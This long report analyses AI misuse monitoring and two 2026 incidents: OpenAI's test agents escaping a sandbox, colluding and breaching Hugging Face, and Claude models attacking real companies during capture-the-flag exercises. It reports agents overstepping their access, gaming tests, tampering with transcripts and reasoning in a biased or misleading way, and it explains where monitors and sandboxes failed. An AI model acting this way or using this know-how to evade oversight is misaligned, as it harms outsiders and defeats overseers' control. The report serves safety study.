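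| One reader for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small reader, then larger reader | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and reader together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two text-reading classifiers, the smaller one had to process all traffic and used about 77% of the computing. The probe does the same job with almost no extra computing and escalates 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the total overhead would be about 1% if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4's traffic.

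The gain in robustness is less certain. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, the attackers found one serious weakness and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. If weaknesses turn up at random, the same number of attempts would have found one or none about 48% of the time in the cascade of two readers and about 12% of the time in the first-generation system. The result is good evidence that the final system, which uses much less compute, is not much weaker than the earlier ones, but poor evidence that it is stronger.

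The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. But in the table above, the first-generation design refused 0.073% of live traffic, and measured from that rate the drop is about a third. The cascade of two readers refused less than the final system.

### What probes cost to run

A probe needs little computation, but running it within the software that serves a model can slow the model's responses. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this effect for a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. They held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.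 Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

This probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and the researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and the language model Kimi K3, which read the text, detected 72.7%. The gap is partly due to training, because Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests, the text-reading monitors did better when the researchers allowed few false alarms. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

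Both kinds of monitor got worse as sessions grew longer, though the probe still performed better. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

A cascade can still require a lot of computing if its later stages are thorough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that monitors the company's own agents in training and testing. Activation classifiers score every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. For example, if an investigation took four times as much computing as the session under review, investigating 5% of sessions would add 20%.

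A probe may also become less reliable when the model is updated, because its weights are fitted to the activations of one version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine changes. A text-reading classifier does not depend on the monitored model's activations. A company that uses probes should at least rerun its labelled tests after every update, including changes meant only to make the model cheaper to run.

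### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

A probe predicts something from a model's internal computation, so it counts as interpretability under the broad definition. Anthropic says its probe builds on its interpretability research. But a flag from the probe does not explain anything. In the worked example, the weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5 separate the two requests, but nobody could tell from them what the probe had recognised. *GateWatch* (2026) reports that the most accurate probe in its comparison had no human-readable rule.

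An engineer who knew that a probe relied on the word "emergency" could predict its false alarms before users encountered them. McKenzie and colleagues found that error by trying out sentences, which is a behavioural test of the probe. They could also display how much each word contributed to a score. This helps a reviewer find where to look in a long conversation, but it doesn't explain why the words mattered.

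Engineers can make a probe's rule partly readable by building the probe from sparse autoencoder features that people have labelled. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that such probes beat ordinary ones when compute was limited. Other comparisons have found no consistent advantage, and calculating the features requires extra computation.

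In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect anything that is missing from the text. They gave models questions with two possible answers, added a hint or a hidden instruction, and trained monitors to predict whether the addition had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model processing an altered copy of the conversation, for example with different wording or formatting.

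The first group, which used the original activations, did better every time, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The gap should have been much larger if those activations held information about why the model had answered as it did that the conversation didn't reveal. Most of what the monitors used was therefore available to anything that read the conversation with that model's understanding of language. The advantage was larger when rewording the question changed the model's answer. Oldfield and colleagues used medium-sized models and a more complex monitor than a weighted sum, so the result may not apply exactly to the probes on live traffic.

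This hardly matters for misuse, because the evidence of a harmful request is usually in the conversation, and a probe can detect it with very little extra compute by using the large model's own processing of the text. It matters much more for an agent that conceals its aims, where the reason to examine activations is to find something that the text does not reveal. A probe's success at detecting weapons requests is weak evidence that it could do that.

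## OpenAI's July 2026 containment failure and the monitors that were not running

OpenAI uses language models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitors read the agents' chain of thought and actions. In July 2026, agents escaped from a test environment elsewhere in the company, where the monitors were not running.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

The monitors examine an agent's reasoning, tool calls and sequence of actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or destructive behaviour. They work offline, but a faster version could eventually check actions before they run, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on the account OpenAI gave in March 2026. By July, the monitors covered most of OpenAI staff's use of coding agents and many of the company's main training runs.

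OpenAI sorts alerts by severity. The highest level is for rare and serious cases, such as an agent that coherently pursues a hidden plan. In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions, and no real conversation reached that level. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were testing the system, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. That is one per 20,000 sessions if the total was 20 million, and about seven a day, which a small team can read properly.

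The monitors also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the monitors miss cases that employees also miss.

In replies to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong post linking to the March account, OpenAI said that several monitors read each session and that some run on older models. The older models offer some protection if the newest model would overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The main problem OpenAI had seen was the agents' excessive focus on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, a tendency that caused far more damage in July.

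### How OpenAI found out

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests left their isolated environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

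The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Communicated without permission and reached the internet during training | An internal team at OpenAI saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
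| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had taken control of | OpenAI shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity tests | OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
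| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasise the chances OpenAI missed in that time. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

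The response on 5 July addressed the flaws the agents had used but not the agents' behaviour. Its leaders did not know about the agents' messages to one another or understand their significance, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Fixing one flaw gives little protection when hundreds of persistent agents are looking for others.

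The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network after the attack on Hugging Face, not the attack itself. OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have traced the attack without the alert.

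Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the European Union's AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If so, a company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on detecting such incidents itself and on the developer disclosing them voluntarily.

### Which layers were missing

| Layer | State during the tests | What happened |
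|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | On | Agents got out through a service that the sandbox let them contact |
| Least privilege | Weak | Until 5 July, many workloads shared one credential for that service |
| Filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests | Off on purpose | They could not block anything |
| Production system prompt and harness | Not used | Agents had only a brief, generic prompt |
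| Automatic review of risky actions | Not used | No second model judged the actions |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running | Nobody received an alert about the agents' reasoning |
| Ordinary security monitoring | On | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Human response | Available | Staff let the test continue after the first alert |

A system prompt contains a model's standing instructions, and a harness is the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools.

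OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it. The main weakness was a permitted connection. Files also left Claude Cowork's sandbox this way, through a site the product needed. In OpenAI's case, agents also gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so stronger isolation would have helped too.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters. The tests, called ExploitGym, measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and a filter that blocks such work would make the measurement useless. OpenAI's finding that its filters would have flagged the agents' outputs isn't very informative, because they would also have flagged an agent that stayed in its sandbox and completed the test as intended.

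That reason doesn't apply to a chain-of-thought monitor, which can alert staff without changing what the model does. A second model could likewise have reviewed attempts to reach outside systems without reviewing actions against the assigned target. In July, filters, production instructions, action review and reasoning monitors were all missing because OpenAI had not extended them to these tests, so four nominally separate safeguards had a common-cause failure.

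No safeguard limited lasting harm to outsiders. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data to a public page, and nobody could undo either.

### What the missing safeguards might have done

OpenAI later tested how several of the missing safeguards would have performed in the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come at least nine days before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

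This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join.

But this was a test in hindsight, with a monitor that OpenAI had expanded since July. OpenAI had also improved its methods for finding these kinds of behaviour during the investigation. The monitor would probably do worse on a new kind of incident.

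Küsters objects that detecting misbehaviour in one session is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would get 300 false alarms. The monitors for coding agents raise far fewer alerts than that, but ordinary coding rarely looks like an attack, whereas every ExploitGym session involves attacking software. A useful monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from other attacks.

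An alert also has to lead to action. Responders investigated the alert on 27 June and traced it to the right test, but the test continued. An earlier page in July would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

OpenAI's second finding is that the production harness and system prompt can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report. The report is inconsistent about the set-up, attributing the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another.

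Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach. A hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack is seven, and agents shared their discoveries, so one success could help the rest. But many agents joined only after finding messages from others, so the group might never have formed if far fewer had started. A system prompt also works only if the model follows it, and Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

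OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If the reviewer missed 30% of dangerous actions, the misses were independent, and an agent needed five such actions to succeed, all five would get through about 0.24% of the time. On average, one or two out of 700 agents would still succeed. Codex's reviewer judges only actions that need extra permission, so it would not stop an agent that escaped without asking for any.

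All of these results come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why, but their remit did not include checking OpenAI's proposed fixes or the claims in its report.

They did find that the agent had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, so that those transcripts misstated some of its actions. This is a problem for any monitor that relies on session records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each side means. Either way, a developer should also record actions from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter the record. OpenAI is adding sensors to the host machines, which could provide such a record.

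### Tasks with no known solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in their messages.

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. An agent must exploit a particular flaw to pass the test, and the designers cannot always tell whether anyone could exploit it. An agent that could not succeed legitimately earned no reward for stopping. Agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to start looking for ways around the test.

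OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find the answers online, but the outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many already had the answer to their task but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores.

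On either account, the agents were cheating on a test and had no long-term plan against OpenAI. A monitor that reserves its highest alert level for coherent scheming could therefore rank this behaviour too low. Severity should depend on what an agent has gained access to as well as on its apparent motive, because an agent that breaks into another company to improve its test score does the same damage as one with a long-term plan.

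Training had made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed old records and found that agents in one of the research model's training runs had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Removing impossible tasks would also help, but a company cannot remove them all from real work because customers often ask for things that can't be done.

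### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network limits. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these sandboxes can contact, and blocking high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models in the more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also monitors more closely which tools the agents access and how they use them.

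OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

Together, the two limits allow about an hour between a worrying finding and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents spent three days on the internet before breaking into Hugging Face, but it would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

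In response, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI describes the cost and delays as significant but does not quantify them.

Monitoring also requires computing power for as long as it runs, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, and careful investigation can be much more expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of API credits over six days on OpenAI's premises to study some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, including their experiments. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

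On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under the new rules, other research was waiting for upgrades, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI has released new models since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan lists under 17 November. That model's low cheating rate is a good sign, but it does not show that OpenAI has finished the new sandboxes or automatic shutdown, or that its monitors would catch another group of agents working together.

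### Why written reasoning is useful but fragile evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Its dozens of authors included Nanda and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Language models learn from human writing and so tend to reason in language that people can read, which creates an opportunity to monitor their reasoning. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes tests of whether a model could evade a monitor when evasion requires difficult reasoning. If the model has to write out a difficult plan to carry it out, a monitor has a chance to read the plan.

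Nothing guarantees that a model's written reasoning is complete or honest. A model can leave out a step it does not need to write down, and in one of Anthropic's evaluation incidents a model's reasoning misled the monitor. Training can also change the written reasoning without changing the model's behaviour.

Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and the run had accidentally applied a penalty for them to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

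Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the signs in its solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | About 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | About 459 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would conclude that cheating had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled.

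In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

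Shah and colleagues warned of this danger, and it is directly relevant to OpenAI's plan to discourage bad behaviour during training. If OpenAI's graders judge the models' reasoning, the training could weaken the monitors that OpenAI has just made mandatory.

In a similar accident, OpenAI graded some models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that an overall monitorability score could miss the resulting harm. If a model had mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of sessions and then stopped mentioning it, the score would barely change. Redwood Research adds that such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so the accident would hide more about the model's aims than about its actions.

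Developers may also fail to notice how well a model can control its reasoning. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote better than any other model tested by October, including newer ones. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's Astra can do more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. *Astra is hard to monitor* cautions that some people have read too much into this, but quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,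 as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

This weakens the most reassuring of OpenAI's hindsight findings, that the monitors would have caught the agents. Those agents wrote openly about breaking the rules, and OpenAI's next generation of models may write less openly. Google DeepMind is investing in chain-of-thought monitoring while preparing for a time when it no longer works. The three security alerts that OpenAI received in June and July are a reason to prepare in the same way, because they came from monitoring networks, services and accounts and did not depend on what the agents wrote.

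## Anthropic's four evaluation incidents, re-examined with every tool

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic then applied its monitors, interpretability tools and several kinds of experiment to the same transcripts, which allows an unusually direct comparison of these methods.

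### What the models did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests were off, as in OpenAI's tests, so that Anthropic could measure the models' full ability.

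| Model | Outcome for outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model reached a security company's live database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In the worst run, it copied user records and deleted an account | The model lost access |
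| Internal research model | Broke into one unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

The seven runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything.

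According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the name clash arose because the company's usual check for real companies with the same name missed this domain, which was not widely known. Irregular's instructions gave the models the target's internal addresses, but according to Anthropic, no prompt told them that everything else was out of bounds. The same exercise led to incidents for several of Irregular's customers. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

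### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. On this account, the models believed they had no internet access and mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Mythos 5's written reasoning seemed to support this. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

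Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, largely withdraws that account. It identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, while a reckless model keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

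Anthropic took each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the run and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly described a result as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. It treated the result as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. Asking the copies directly may explain some of the gap, but the model could evidently recognise the evidence when it was not carrying out an attack.

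Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero at publication, around action 1,400. Someone who read only the reasoning next to the harmful act would therefore have seen a model that seemed sure it was harming nobody, although its doubts were much easier to find when it was choosing its plan.

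The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but its contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of one belief.

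Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none.

The July post had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three models covered, stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, half of the replays would still be going after about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely related, some replays might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is nearer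 the truth, but the single run in which the model stopped was clearly weak evidence about how it behaves.

The configuration error was still the direct cause, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The false statement about internet access probably contributed too. These failures explain how the models reached real systems, but not why they then read the evidence so selectively.

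### Four monitors on the same transcripts

Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the first three incidents it found. It has not studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, partly because it found that one later.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Offline monitor, with the written reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
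| Offline monitor, without the written reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Flagged nothing | Not reported |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Auto mode, Claude Code's blocking monitor, would have done well against Mythos 5 partly because it does not read the agent's reasoning, including the model's argument about a simulation. Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, and auto mode usually refused that too. If each action had an independent 66% chance of refusal, any three consecutive actions would all be refused about 29% of the time, so auto mode would soon have paused and asked the user. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real company after a refusal.

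The 7% figure is low because the internal research model's work looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block activities intended as part of such an exercise. As in most of its earlier misses, auto mode misjudged what the user had authorised. Auto mode also pauses after 20 refusals in a session. Since 7% of the roughly 500 actions in this attack is about 35, the pause might eventually have brought in a person, but perhaps too late to prevent the break-in.

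The offline monitor is a prompted copy of Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second stage that filters its flags. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

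Monitors should sometimes read the reasoning. The internal research model's actions alone did not reveal that anyone had come to harm, and the monitor caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alert. That would have flagged all three incidents, but it would cost nearly twice as much and could produce many more false alarms.

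Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for attacks, would have ended all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens. The exercise's instructions describe an attack, which was probably enough to trigger the classifiers. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers would therefore have blocked the permitted attack on the fictional company as readily as the attack on a real one, which is why testers switch such filters off.

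Irregular describes the same difficulty from the tester's side. Its logs are full of suspicious activity, which most existing monitoring tools flag even though the exercise calls for it. Fewer than one run in 10,000 goes wrong, so almost every alert would be a false alarm.

Anthropic has since built narrower blocking monitors for its internal tests, which look for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, though this was a test in hindsight, like OpenAI's tests of its own monitors. An advantage of the new monitors is that they depend much less on what a model believes about its surroundings, because a connection to the public internet is a warning sign even if the model thinks the internet is fake.

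### Replaying the runs with edited evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have changed the models' behaviour. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, let it continue many times and count how often it still takes the harmful action. The method does not rely on the model's own account of its motives.

| Change to the transcript | Model | Result |
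|---|---|---|
| Technical signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Little change in its actions |
| An explicit statement that a host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | No uploads by the original route, but 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
| A user message limiting the task to named systems | Mythos 5 | 90% stopped at once |
| The same message, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | 40% stopped |
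| A record showing that the company had existed for years | Opus 4.7 | 67% acted against the company, compared with 69% before |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | 23% acted, nearly all only reading data |
| A firmer note from the user forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | None acted |
| Permission to abandon a broken task | Internal research model | All gave up within four turns of losing the target |

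The first result is the most worrying. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without those signs, which is further reason to doubt that its stated belief was driving its behaviour. Only an explicit statement reliably made it abandon its original plan.

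The user message limiting the task stopped 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, 55% after one further turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. Without the message, none stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. These runs contained more than a thousand actions each, so a single sentence at the start is unlikely to be enough. The software that runs the agent could repeat the limits after every tool result. This would give the model more text to process, and the model might come to ignore a message it had read a thousand times.

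Opus 4.7's behaviour changed in response to permission but not to added realism, as its own reasoning would suggest. It already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference.

The option to abandon the task may be the most useful of these changes, because it removes a reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic told the internal research model that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the session by giving a valid reason and would not be penalised. The model always took this option if it was offered when the target went offline. If Anthropic offered it later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Unambiguous evidence that the systems were real worked less well on its own, because the model left those systems alone in every replay but always started looking for other targets that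 might be simulated.

The Opus 4.6 incident fits this result. That model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised the problem and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried seven more times. A working exit might well have prevented the incident. However, a model could also use an exit to avoid tasks that are merely hard, which would make it look less capable than it is, so somebody has to check the reasons it gives.

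Resampling is limited because the replays start in the middle of a run, with the model's earlier misbehaviour still in its context, and because another Claude model makes up the tool results in the longer replays. AI graders also judged most of the outputs. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both sides of a comparison.

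### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to check whether Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down when it claimed its environment was simulated. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description included a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation.

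A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps," at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text that Anthropic used as a control.

Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. Anthropic found a sign of rationalisation in 103 of them, about 4%, counting a sign only if it appeared in at least three of five repeated descriptions of the same answer.

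Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive by themselves. The autoencoder can invent details, and the template lens scores only single words. The 4% may also have an innocent explanation, because the model was arguing in those answers that its environment was simulated, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might just summarise the text.

One comparison partly answers that objection. The internal research model showed the same sign in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But the two groups of answers also differ in content, so the tool could still be summarising the text. A better check of the 19% would be to run the autoencoder on sessions where the environment really is simulated and count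 how often it signals that the environment is real. If that rate were also near 19%, the finding would mean very little.

The interpretability results support the same conclusion as the behavioural ones but add little evidence for it. The test with isolated tool results gave stronger evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, and it required no access to activations.

### Newer models in a replica of the test

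Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same trap, a task whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. It counted how many of 150 runs included severely harmful behaviour, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 behaved this way in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The gap between Mythos 5 and its two successors is far too large to be chance, but the successors differ from each other by well within sampling error.

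None of these figures estimates how often the models misbehave in ordinary work, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often customers give Claude an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, and in this exercise it was right. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

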